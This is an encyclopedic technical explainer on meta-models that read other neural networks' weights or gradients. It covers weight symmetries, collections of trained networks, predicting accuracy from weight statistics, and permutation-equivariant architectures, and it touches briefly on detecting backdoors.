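# Meta-models that read another neural network's weights or gradients

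## What it means to train one network on the weights or gradients of another

A meta-model is a neural network, or a simpler classifier, that takes another neural network as input. It learns from a collection of trained networks, much as an image classifier learns from photographs. It receives the numbers that make up each network and predicts something about that network, such as its accuracy or whether it has a hidden fault. Some meta-models output altered numbers, which define a changed network. The network that the meta-model reads is the base network. Papers also call meta-models metanetworks, neural functionals or weight space networks.

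Weight space learning is the field's name, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for all research that treats trained weights as a kind of data. The field took shape in February 2020 with two papers. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that recover from a network's weights the choices behind its training, such as the dataset and the optimiser. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) predicted networks' accuracy from their weights. Ateniese and colleagues had earlier fitted a meta-classifier to hidden Markov models and support vector machines, two older kinds of learned model, to infer facts about undisclosed training data. The field has since become more ambitious, and an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Weight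 Space Learning*, outlined a route to a general-purpose "foundation model for neural networks".

### Weights, gradients and training

Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The term "weights" usually includes the biases too. A network's weights, written out in some order, form one long list, θ.

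Training sets these numbers. The developer picks a loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, and averages it over a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight in θ, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with another batch. Unlike the weights, a gradient is therefore specific to a set of examples as well as to a network.

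### The learning problem

The training data of a meta-model are pairs (θᵢ, yᵢ), where θᵢ holds the weights of the i-th base network and yᵢ is its label. The developer chooses a function g with adjustable parameters of its own and fits them so that g(θᵢ) comes close to yᵢ. For a numerical label this usually means minimising the mean squared error,

(1/N) Σᵢ (g(θᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

over the N networks in the fit. The test then uses networks that played no part in it. Han and colleagues divide the work into an encoder, z = φ(θ), which compresses the weights into a short vector, and a predictor, y = g(z), and apply the word "meta-model" to the two together.

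Unterthiner and colleagues obtained their pairs by drawing training recipes at random (learning rate, starting weights, activation function and so on), training one small image classifier under each, and measuring its accuracy on separate test images. Since the images come from one fixed distribution, every list of weights has exactly one true accuracy. The meta-model therefore approximates a real function from θ to y, though nobody can write that function down. The approximation only has to hold for lists that training produces, which makes the problem easier but also means that a good score on held-out networks from one collection is only weak evidence that the meta-model will work on networks produced in other ways. Even within one collection, the score can mislead if the test set contains near-copies of training networks. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this by using a single random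 seed per recipe.

The accuracy predictor returns one number for the whole network. A backdoor detector classifies the network as clean or faulty. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

Other meta-models score a single input. Their training pairs can all come from one base network, with a gradient for each input in place of θᵢ. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses this approach to flag wrong answers from language models. For each question, it computes the gradient of the loss on a stock reply, either affirming ("Sure") or declining ("Unfortunately"). It compares that gradient, layer by layer, with average gradients from questions that the model had answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined, and a small transformer makes the final prediction from the similarities. Earlier, *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks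 Based on Gradient Information* (2018) treated a large gradient as a warning that a prediction may be wrong, because the network would need a lot of re-learning to accommodate the prediction if it were true.

A meta-model can also output a new set of weights. *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) gives a meta-model a large trained network and a smaller network's starting weights, and the meta-model outputs better starting weights for the smaller network. Ordinary training then makes the small network imitate the large one, a process called distillation. The best result came on tiny networks that each store one handwritten digit as a function from position to brightness. On these, the median speed-up was 8.89 times over the best starting point obtained by pruning the large network, although 13% of the held-out cases missed the target within the training budget.

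### Hypernetworks and activation probes

A meta-model takes another network's weights or gradients as input, so outputting weights does not by itself make a network a meta-model. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another. In *Parametric Skills* (2026), the input is a written description of a skill rather than a trained network. A text encoder turns the description into a vector, which the hypernetwork maps to a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank change to a large model's weights. The training signal typically differs too. Han and colleagues explain that a hypernetwork has no correct weights to copy, so the generated network attempts a task and its loss is backpropagated to the hypernetwork. The system of Dayan and colleagues also outputs weights, but it is a meta-model because it reads a trained network to produce them.

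*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe as a classifier that predicts a property of a network's input, such as its sentiment, from activations, which are the numbers that neurons output while the network processes that input. A probe therefore needs a forward pass for every example, while a meta-model that reads weights needs none. A meta-model that reads gradients is more like a probe, since computing a gradient also requires an input, plus a backward pass. Kamat and colleagues argue that the backward pass adds information, because activations are a snapshot of one layer, while gradients record how sensitive the prediction is to each weight.

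High probe accuracy shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Likewise, a meta-model that predicts networks' accuracy well uses a feature of the weights that correlates with accuracy in its collection of networks, but that feature may not help cause it.

### Why weights are hard to read

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single weight means anything by itself. A more serious problem is that networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

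Take a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. The incoming weights are 1 and −2, the outgoing weights 3 and 1. The network computes

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−2x),

and its list of weights is (1, −2, 3, 1). A positive input gets through the first neuron only, so f(2) = 6. A negative input gets through the second only, so f(−1) = 2.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, changes every position in the list, which becomes (−2, 1, 1, 3). The network's output stays the same, a property called permutation symmetry, because the network adds the same two terms in the other order.

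Doubling the first neuron's incoming weight in the original network and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged. The list becomes (2, −2, 1.5, 1), and because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x), the new term 1.5·ReLU(2x) equals the old 3·ReLU(x). This is called scale symmetry, and it holds for any positive factor. It fails for negative factors. For example, a factor of −1 gives the list (−1, −2, −3, 1), and f(2) drops from 6 to 0.

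| Network | List of weights | f(2) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −2, 3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Neurons swapped | (−2, 1, 1, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| First neuron rescaled by 2 | (2, −2, 1.5, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Last weight raised to 2 | (1, −2, 3, 2) | 6 | 4 |

Ordinary distance between two lists of weights is a poor guide to whether they compute the same function. The swapped list computes the same function as the original even though it lies √26, or about 5.1, away, while the list in the bottom row computes a different function at a distance of 1. Eilertsen and colleagues warn that in real collections, too, two networks from the same training recipe can lie further apart than two from different recipes.

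For a layer of any width, write wⱼ, bⱼ and aⱼ for the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of neuron j, and σ for the activation function. The layer contributes Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Reordering the terms of a sum leaves the sum alone, which gives permutation symmetry for every σ that all the neurons share. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the rescaling as

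(wⱼ, bⱼ, aⱼ) → (αwⱼ, αbⱼ, aⱼ/α), for α > 0,

which is harmless whenever σ(αz) = α·σ(z). ReLU satisfies the condition. The S-shaped function tanh does not, but it permits a sign flip of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together.

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so the small classifiers of Unterthiner and colleagues, with three layers of 16 filters each, have (16!)³ orderings each, or about 9 × 10³⁹. Two settings of the weights can also be equivalent without being related by reordering or rescaling. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0, which outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1.

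Gradients have the same problem. Suppose the example network should output 5 at x = 2, and the loss is the squared error, (f(2) − 5)². The gradient of the original network is (12, 0, 4, 0), with zeros for the neuron that is off at this input. The swapped network has gradient (0, 12, 0, 4). In general, the gradient reorders along with the weights, and *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) bases its gradient-reading architecture on this fact. The rescaled network has gradient (6, 0, 8, 0). The entry for the doubled weight has halved, and the entry for the halved weight has doubled.

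An accuracy predictor should give the original and the swapped network the same number. If π·θ is the reordered list, this means g(π·θ) = g(θ), and a meta-model that meets this requirement is invariant. If the output is itself a set of weights for the same architecture, it should be reordered in the same way, so g(π·θ) = π·g(θ), and the meta-model is equivariant. Whether the meta-model should also ignore rescaling depends on the label. Ma and colleagues ask for invariance to every function-preserving change only where the label depends on the function alone. If the label is the strength of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, the sizes of the weights are evidence about the label, and a meta-model that ignores scale could discard some of that evidence.

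### Reading the weights or running the network

Running a network on test examples is the obvious way to measure its accuracy, and often the best. With 1,000 labelled images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.3 percentage points. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that held-out data would give "a very strong baseline", and they got their own labels from such tests, on about 15,000 networks for each fit. Their main reason for using weights alone is to gain insight into training, and they list saved computation as a minor advantage.

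The case for using a meta-model is stronger when suitable test data are missing, as they may be for a network downloaded without its dataset. It is also stronger when there are many networks to examine. According to Ma and colleagues, public repositories hold millions of trained networks, and once trained, a meta-model needs one pass over each network's weights.

The strongest reason to read the weights is that they can contain evidence of faults that testing misses. If we add a third neuron to the example, with incoming weight 1, bias −100 and outgoing weight 50, it outputs zero for every input up to 100. A tester who tries inputs between −10 and 10 will therefore see no difference from the original network, but at x = 102 the neuron adds 100 to the output. The numbers 1, −100 and 50 are in the weights whichever inputs are tested. A backdoor works the same way, with a trigger that testers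 are unlikely to hit by chance. Ma and colleagues raise a related worry that methods characterising a network by its responses to chosen inputs can miss whatever those inputs do not expose. A fault can still be hard to find among millions of other weights, and a meta-model can only recognise it after training on networks with similar faults.

### Measures of success

For numerical labels the usual score is R², the share of variation that the predictions explain. It equals 1 minus the predictor's mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average. Suppose the accuracies in a collection typically lie 10 points from their average and the predictor typically misses by 2. Then R² = 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a predictor that does no better than guessing the average scores 0 or less. R² depends heavily on the spread of the collection. If the accuracies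 lie only 3 points from their average and the predictor still misses by 2, R² falls to 0.56. A high R² can therefore reflect a zoo (a collection of trained networks) that mixes excellent networks with failed ones.

Kendall's τ measures how well predictions rank the networks, regardless of the predicted values. It is the number of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four networks make six pairs, so five right and one wrong gives τ = 4/6, or about 0.67. Unterthiner and colleagues used τ when they applied a predictor fitted to networks trained on one dataset to networks trained on another. Most of their networks for handwritten digits exceeded 60% accuracy, while the best for small photographs reached about 55%, so a predictor fitted to the digit networks was wrong about the photograph networks' overall level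 of accuracy. It still ranked them well, with τ = 0.80, which means that, ties aside, nine in ten pairs were in the right order.

Detectors sort cases into two classes, so they need a different score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores above a randomly chosen sound one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, Grad Detect scored 0.80 to 0.86 across eleven language models. Activation probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scored 0.904 to 0.925 on the same benchmark. The set-ups differ too much for these figures to rank the methods, but they show that simpler tools are serious alternatives to gradient readers.

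A detector with a high AUROC can also produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of backdoored networks and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. In a repository of 10,000 networks, ten of them backdoored, it would flag nine backdoored networks and about 500 clean ones.

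## Collections of trained networks, and predicting accuracy from weight statistics

Researchers usually build their own model zoos to train meta-models, because networks on public sites seldom come with a record of their training. The choices researchers make when building a zoo determine how hard the prediction task is and how meaningful a good score is.

### Building a zoo

Building a collection of trained networks starts with choosing a task and an architecture, which is the layout of layers and connections. Unterthiner and colleagues chose image classification and a network small enough that all its weights could be fed to an off-the-shelf regressor. The network has 4,970 weights in three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final dense layer, which turns the filters' averaged responses into ten class scores. They used four datasets: MNIST (handwritten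 digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They converted the colour images to greyscale so that one architecture would fit all four.

For each dataset, Unterthiner and colleagues drew 30,000 training recipes at random. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 100 and the penalty on large weights by a factor of a million. Each recipe used one of three optimisers, either ReLU or tanh as the activation function, and one of five ways of drawing the starting weights. A network might train on all of the images or only 10% of them.

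The team then trained every network for 86 epochs, or passes through its training images, even if it had stopped improving, because they wanted findings that would also hold for half-trained networks. They discarded the few runs that failed numerically, which left 119,981 networks. Many of these had learned nothing. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was around 10%, the result of guessing among ten classes.

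Someone building a collection can get more data from each training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. For *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) saved one before training and one after every epoch, so a run of 50 epochs gave 51 checkpoints, each with its own measured accuracy. Saving checkpoints takes little extra work, but 51 from one run are much less useful than 51 separate networks, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. Because of this similarity, they kept all the checkpoints of a run in the same set when they divided the data into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets. Runs that share a recipe and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, can still end up in different sets.

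Accuracies in a zoo spread much more widely when the recipe varies. Schürholt and colleagues built some zoos from a single recipe with 1,000 seeds and others from a grid of recipes with ten seeds each. For MNIST, the standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.9 percentage points with a single recipe and 30.7 with varied recipes. A prediction error of one point would give an R² close to 1 in the varied-recipe zoo and below 0 in the single-recipe zoo.

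### From small classifiers to vision transformers

Schürholt and colleagues published 27 zoos covering eight image datasets, with 50,360 networks and 2,585,360 checkpoints. They also gradually removed weights from copies of the networks, which produced another 1,259,000 checkpoints. Most of the networks have between 2,464 and 10,853 weights, but three of the zoos use ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. The zoos took around 30,000 CPU hours to produce, according to *Hyper-Representations* (2024).

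*MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) trained its networks on the home computers of more than 2,200 volunteers. The networks are recurrent, meaning they process a sequence one step at a time. Each imitates a simple machine that turns a series of input signals into outputs. A network was included only after its loss had fallen below 10⁻⁵, so the collection is no use for predicting accuracy. Its labels record which machine each network imitates and whether the training data contained a backdoor. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) added labels for the shape of the loss around the trained weights, and concluded that predicting these labels with high fidelity would take more than simple weight statistics.

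None of these collections reflects how developers now produce most large networks. Developers usually take a network already trained on a big dataset and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own task. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) copied this process in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*. They pre-trained ten vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The 240 fine-tuned networks form ten tight clusters, so they are less varied than their number suggests. On average, a fine-tuned network lay at a distance of 325 from its pre-trained parent, while two pre-trained networks lay 2,753 apart.

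Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, found neither of the existing large-network zoos good enough for a benchmark. The ResNet-18 networks of Schürholt and colleagues differ only in their seeds, and only a small part of the vision transformer zoo was public. They therefore built three zoos of their own. The first has 8,000 ResNet-18 checkpoints, five from each of 1,600 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random learning rates and weight decay. The second has 728 vision transformers, fine-tuned from five pre-trained ones. The third also varies the architecture. It has 1,015 transformers with between 2.0 and 85.9 million weights, which the team cut out of eight larger pre-trained ones and fine-tuned.

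| Zoo | Training runs | Weights per network | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unterthiner and colleagues | 119,981 | 4,970 | recipe |
| Clemens | 182,000 | 4,364 or 136,846 | task, seed |
| Schürholt and colleagues | 50,360 | 2,464 to 11.3 million | recipe, seed |
| Falk and colleagues, vision transformers | 250 | about 21 million | pre-training, recipe, seed |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 1,600 | 11.2 million | recipe, seed |
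| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, fixed transformer | 728 | 21.7 million | pre-trained parent, recipe, seed |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, varying transformer | 1,015 | 2.0 to 85.9 million | architecture, parent, recipe, seed |

Collections of larger networks have contained fewer networks. Unterthiner and colleagues could fit each predictor to 15,000 independently trained networks, while the training part of the new ResNet-18 zoo comes from 1,120 runs. Adapter zoos are an exception, because making an adapter takes little compute when only the small added matrices need training. Han and colleagues list one zoo with 161,000 LoRA adapters for an image generator.

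### Public repositories

The alternative is to collect networks already shared in public repositories. In TWIML AI's *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026), Borth, a co-author of several of the zoos above, argues that these networks, which took millions of GPU hours to train, are a neglected source of knowledge that can be reused without repeating the training. They also vary in ways that a grid of training settings chosen in a lab would not reproduce.

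Most of these networks are undocumented, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) points out. A network with no reported accuracy has no label for a meta-model to predict, and accuracy figures from different test sets are not comparable. Without the training recipe, it is hard to check whether a meta-model has learned about accuracy or about some habit of the developers who tend to produce accurate networks. If nobody recorded which network a developer started from, closely related networks can end up in both the meta-model's training and test sets.

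Family relationships between networks are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Falk and colleagues tested MoTHeR, an existing method that uses simple features of the weights to infer which network descends from which, on their vision transformers. They scored it by F1, which penalises both missed and false links and has a maximum of 1. MoTHeR scored 0.82 for successive checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run, 0.09 for descendants that differed in their random seed, and 0 for those that differed in the optimiser. Purpose-built zoos avoid the problem because the builder knows every network's parent, but they cover a much narrower range of networks.

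### The summary-statistics model

The simplest successful meta-model takes summary statistics of a network's weights as input instead of the individual weights. For each layer, Unterthiner and colleagues separated the biases from the other weights and computed seven statistics for each group: the mean, variance, minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. For a four-layer network, this gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers in place of the original 4,970 weights and biases. Recent papers call this kind of model StatNN.

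A regressor then maps the 56 numbers to an accuracy. Gradient-boosted decision trees worked best. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the largest bias in the last layer exceeds 0.1, and outputs a number that depends on the results. Boosting fits the first tree to the labels and each later tree to the errors that remain, then adds up the outputs. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the trees reached an R² of 0.984 and a neural network reached 0.980. A weighted sum of the 56 numbers, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, reached only 0.727, so the relation between these numbers and accuracy is far from linear.

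The model's prediction does not depend on the order of neurons in a hidden layer. Reordering them moves weights within layers but never from one layer to another, and none of the seven statistics depends on order. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the first layer had weights 1 and −2 and the second had 3 and 1, so the layer means are −0.5 and 2. Swapping the neurons gives (−2, 1) and (1, 3), with the same means. Rescaling, however, can change the statistics even when the network's function stays the same. For example, doubling the first incoming weight and halving the first outgoing weight preserves the function but changes the means to 0 and 1.25.

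The statistics discard each weight's position within its layer. Swapping only the two outgoing weights in the example gives the list (1, −2, 1, 3). Every statistic stays the same, but f(2) falls from 6 to 2 and f(−1) rises from 2 to 6. Similarly, randomly shuffling the weights within each layer of a good image classifier would almost certainly ruin it, but the meta-model would still predict high accuracy. The meta-model works because training does not produce shuffled networks, but it would be very easy to fool deliberately.

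Weight statistics usually predict accuracy better than the raw weights do. Schürholt and colleagues fitted linear models to both on their MNIST zoos with varied recipes. When every network had a fresh seed, the raw weights gave an R² of −0.11 and the statistics 0.69. When the same ten seeds recurred throughout the zoo, the raw weights gave 0.67 and the statistics 0.70. This is probably because networks with the same seed and initialization method start from the same weights, so a given position in the list of weights means something similar in each, which is not the case with fresh seeds.

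### What Unterthiner and colleagues found

For each of the four datasets, Unterthiner and colleagues used half of the networks to fit and tune the predictors and kept the other half for one final test. They tried 1,000 settings for every combination of regressor and input. These are the R² scores of the boosted trees:

| Input to the predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
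| 56 per-layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Last layer's weights only | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Seven statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training recipe only | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Learning rate only | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

The 56 statistics predict accuracy better than the full list of weights they are computed from. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the regressors could not compute quantiles from the raw weights, since this requires sorting, and that learning from a shorter input takes fewer examples.

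The recipe is an important baseline, because a meta-model might only infer the recipe from the weights and predict the accuracy that recipe usually gives. The published errors imply that accuracies in the CIFAR-10 zoo have a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points, which puts the typical error at about 3 points when predicting from the recipe and 1.5 points when predicting from the statistics. For MNIST, the errors are 8.5 and 2.5 points, respectively. The weights therefore contain information about how a particular run turned out that these regressors could not get from the recipe alone.

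Part of the high R² may come from simply detecting whether training worked at all. When Unterthiner and colleagues inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand, they found that those trained with two of the three optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, fell into a successful group and a group with accuracy close to chance. All biases had started at zero. After training, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in every successful one. The high R² reflects the many such failures in the collection, and a developer choosing among ten competent networks would face a harder problem.

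Another test suggests that the predictors made little use of how a network's weights were arranged, even when that information was available. The team randomly shuffled the weights within each of a network's three convolutional layers, keeping biases separate, and ran the boosted trees fitted to all 4,970 weights on the result. The predicted accuracy changed by only 1.3 points on average.

The generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones, is harder to predict than accuracy. It is a natural target for a method without test data, because developers always know a network's training accuracy. Using linear models on layer statistics, Schürholt and colleagues predicted accuracy with an R² between 0.69 and 0.91 in their varied-recipe zoos, but predicted the gap with an R² between 0.09 and 0.47.

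### Transfer to other datasets and networks

Besides the transfer from digits to photographs described earlier, Unterthiner and colleagues tested every other combination of datasets, without any refitting. These are the values of Kendall's τ:

| Fitted to networks for | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
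| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Even in the worst transfer, from house numbers to handwritten digits, the predictor ranks about four in five pairs of networks correctly. This is good evidence that some signs of successful training are common to all four tasks. All the networks shared the same architecture and range of training recipes, so the result is not evidence of transfer to arbitrary networks.

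The team also tested the predictor on 216 much larger ResNets, which other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 in colour. Because these networks have more layers, the predictor could use only the 14 statistics of the last layer. Its rankings were much less accurate, with τ between 0.28 and 0.59 depending on the width of the network. At all three widths, the predictions matched training accuracy better than test accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. In the widest networks, τ was 0.50 for training accuracy and 0.32 for test accuracy. The small classifiers in the zoo had hardly overfitted, so their training and test accuracies were almost the same, and the predictor could not learn from them to distinguish the two. It is therefore least reliable for networks that have memorised their training data, where an independent estimate of test accuracy would be most useful.

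### How the size and variety of the zoo matter

On the ResNet-18 zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, a summary-statistics model reached a τ of 0.68 with 10% of the training checkpoints, 0.82 with half of them and 0.84 with all 5,600. More data of the same kind would probably help it little. Tracking which neurons each weight connects, which the statistics model doesn't do, seems to matter more, since a graph metanetwork that does so scored 0.90 on the full set. The amount of data needed also depends on what is being predicted. For predicting how badly corrupted images affect a network, the statistics model scored 0.85 with 10% of the data and 0.86 with all of it.

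The main study of variety in collections of trained networks is about generating weights instead of predicting accuracy. In *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) trained a meta-model called SANE to compress and reconstruct the weights of ResNet-18 networks. They then sampled new networks from it and measured their accuracy without further training.

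| SANE trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 networks | 30.2% | 14.9% | 23.3% |
| 100 CIFAR-100 networks | 18.5% | 8.1% | 16.4% |
| Both, 200 networks | 62.5% | 32.0% | 49.5% |

The mixed zoo has twice as many networks, so its advantage in this comparison could come from variety, size or both. Single-dataset zoos enlarged to the same size gave much better results than before, but still worse than the mixed zoo's. In further runs with between 50 and 300 networks from one to three datasets, adding more networks for the same dataset stopped helping fairly early, and adding datasets without enough networks for each made the results worse. Training on a single-dataset zoo also biased SANE. A SANE trained on CIFAR-10 networks, which have ten classes, did better on other ten-class datasets, and one trained on CIFAR-100 networks did better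 on a dataset with many classes.

These figures warrant some caution. For each dataset, including those absent from SANE's training, the team supplied five trained networks as examples, generated 200 candidates and kept the ten that scored best on validation images. The generated networks are also much less accurate than ordinary ResNet-18 networks in the zoos of Schürholt and colleagues, which average 92% on CIFAR-10. The experiment did not test whether accuracy predictors would benefit from variety in the same way, though that seems plausible.

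### When to predict accuracy and when to measure it

For anyone with a few hundred labelled examples of the task, running the network on them is normally a better way to estimate its accuracy. With 300 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. This method works for any architecture and training recipe, including recipes not represented in a zoo. It also measures accuracy on the user's own data, while a meta-model estimates accuracy on the data used to compute the zoo's accuracy labels.

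On networks from the same zoo as its training networks, the summary-statistics model is surprisingly competitive with direct testing. Its error of 1.5 points on the CIFAR-10 networks is about what a test with 1,100 images would give for a network with 40% accuracy. Its error on the MNIST networks is about what a test with roughly 150 images would give for a network with 90% accuracy. But building the zoo that such a predictor needs already requires test data, because the accuracy labels come from it.

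The predictor is more useful on a new task that has no test data, but there it can only rank networks. Even then, testing the networks on a small labelled sample can rank them about as well. Suppose the accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks follow a bell curve around 30% with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Testing each network on 100 labelled images, which usually take an afternoon at most to label, would rank them with a τ of about 0.76, and 300 images would give about 0.86. The predictors carried over from other datasets scored between 0.74 and 0.80.

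Predicted accuracy still has some uses. Someone searching a large repository for networks of a familiar type, with no examples of the original task, could use it to draw up a shortlist and then test the candidates properly. It could also be used to flag a network whose claimed accuracy looks implausible, unless the uploader has altered the weights to deceive the predictor.

Forecasting is perhaps the best use for predicting accuracy from weights, because a test set can measure only a network's current accuracy. *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022) describes earlier work in which predicting final accuracy from weights early in training worked better than extrapolating the learning curve, and it pursues the same idea with a large pre-trained network. A developer running hundreds of training jobs could use such forecasts to stop unpromising ones early. The jobs are likely to use similar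 training recipes, and each finished job adds a labelled example, so the search also produces a suitable collection of networks for training the predictor.

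## Meta-models built to ignore the ordering of neurons

The summary-statistics model ignores the order of a network's hidden neurons because it discards every weight's position within its layer. A regressor that takes the raw weights keeps the positions but must learn from examples that reordered networks are equivalent. Researchers have three main ways to keep the positions while ignoring the order. They can train the meta-model on copies of the base networks with their hidden neurons shuffled, restrict the meta-model's layers to operations that commute with reordering, or turn each base network into a graph, whose nodes have no order.

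### Training on shuffled copies

Shuffling needs no new architecture. The developer randomly reorders each base network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, and adds the result to the training set under the same label. But a network can have far too many orderings to cover this way. Each of the small classifiers of Unterthiner and colleagues has about 9 × 10³⁹ orderings, so a million shuffled copies of one classifier would cover about one in 10³⁴ of them.

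In early 2023, *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues) and *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues) tested how well shuffling works. Both used tiny networks that each store one image, like the digit networks of Dayan and colleagues. The meta-model had to name the digit or item of clothing in the image from the weights alone. There are ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. Each team made its own image-storing networks, so the columns are comparable only within a team.

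| Meta-model | Navon, digits | Navon, clothing | Zhou, digits | Zhou, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network on raw weights | 17.6% | 19.9% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Same, with shuffled copies | 29.3% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 15.9% |
| Same, after aligning the networks | 59.0% | 47.8% | – | – |
| Equivariant layers | 85.7% | 67.1% | 92.9% | 75.6% |

Shuffling helped only slightly. Zhou and colleagues report that the fully connected networks struggled to fit even their training data, and that shuffling made this worse. Aligning the networks before training the meta-model was much more effective. This means reordering each network's neurons to match a common reference as closely as possible. But finding the best match is computationally hard, and Navon and colleagues warn that it gets harder with larger networks and larger collections.

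### Layers that commute with reordering

Both teams got their best results by building the symmetry into the meta-model. Let W be the matrix of weights between two layers, where Wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron k in the earlier layer to neuron j in the later one. Row j holds the weights entering neuron j, and column k holds the weights leaving neuron k. The simplest equivariant layer replaces each entry with a weighted sum:

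H(W)ⱼₖ = d·Wⱼₖ + c·(mean of row j) + b·(mean of column k) + a·(mean of W).

Training sets the four coefficients, and every entry shares them. An unrestricted linear layer on a 2×2 matrix would have 16 coefficients, one for each pair of input and output entries.

Suppose W has rows (1, 3) and (5, 11), and the coefficients are d = 1, c = 2, b = 3 and a = −1. The row means are 2 and 8, the column means are 3 and 7, and the overall mean is 5. The top-left output is therefore 1 + 2·2 + 3·3 − 5 = 9. Repeating the calculation for every entry, and for reordered versions of W, gives:

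| | Rows of the input | Rows of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3), (5, 11) | (9, 23), (25, 43) |
| Rows swapped | (5, 11), (1, 3) | (25, 43), (9, 23) |
| Columns swapped | (3, 1), (11, 5) | (23, 9), (43, 25) |

Swapping the rows of the input swaps the rows of the output and changes nothing else, and the same is true of columns. This holds for any matrix and any coefficients, because each row's mean moves with the row, while the column means and the overall mean don't change.

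Real networks have several weight matrices, and the orderings of neighbouring matrices are linked. Reordering a hidden layer moves the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next in the same way. A layer that treats each matrix separately loses track of which outgoing weights belong to which incoming ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore add averages from the adjacent matrices. If inⱼ is the mean of the weights entering neuron j, outⱼ the mean of those leaving it, and m⁽ˢ⁾ the mean of the network's s-th matrix, the full layer (leaving out biases) is

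H(W)ⱼₖ = d·Wⱼₖ + c·inⱼ + c′·outⱼ + b·outₖ + b′·inₖ + Σₛ aₛ·m⁽ˢ⁾.

The terms inⱼ and outₖ are the row and column means from before. The new terms are outⱼ, from the next matrix, and inₖ, from the previous one. Each weight is combined with averages over the weights that enter or leave the two neurons it connects, plus an average for each matrix in the network.

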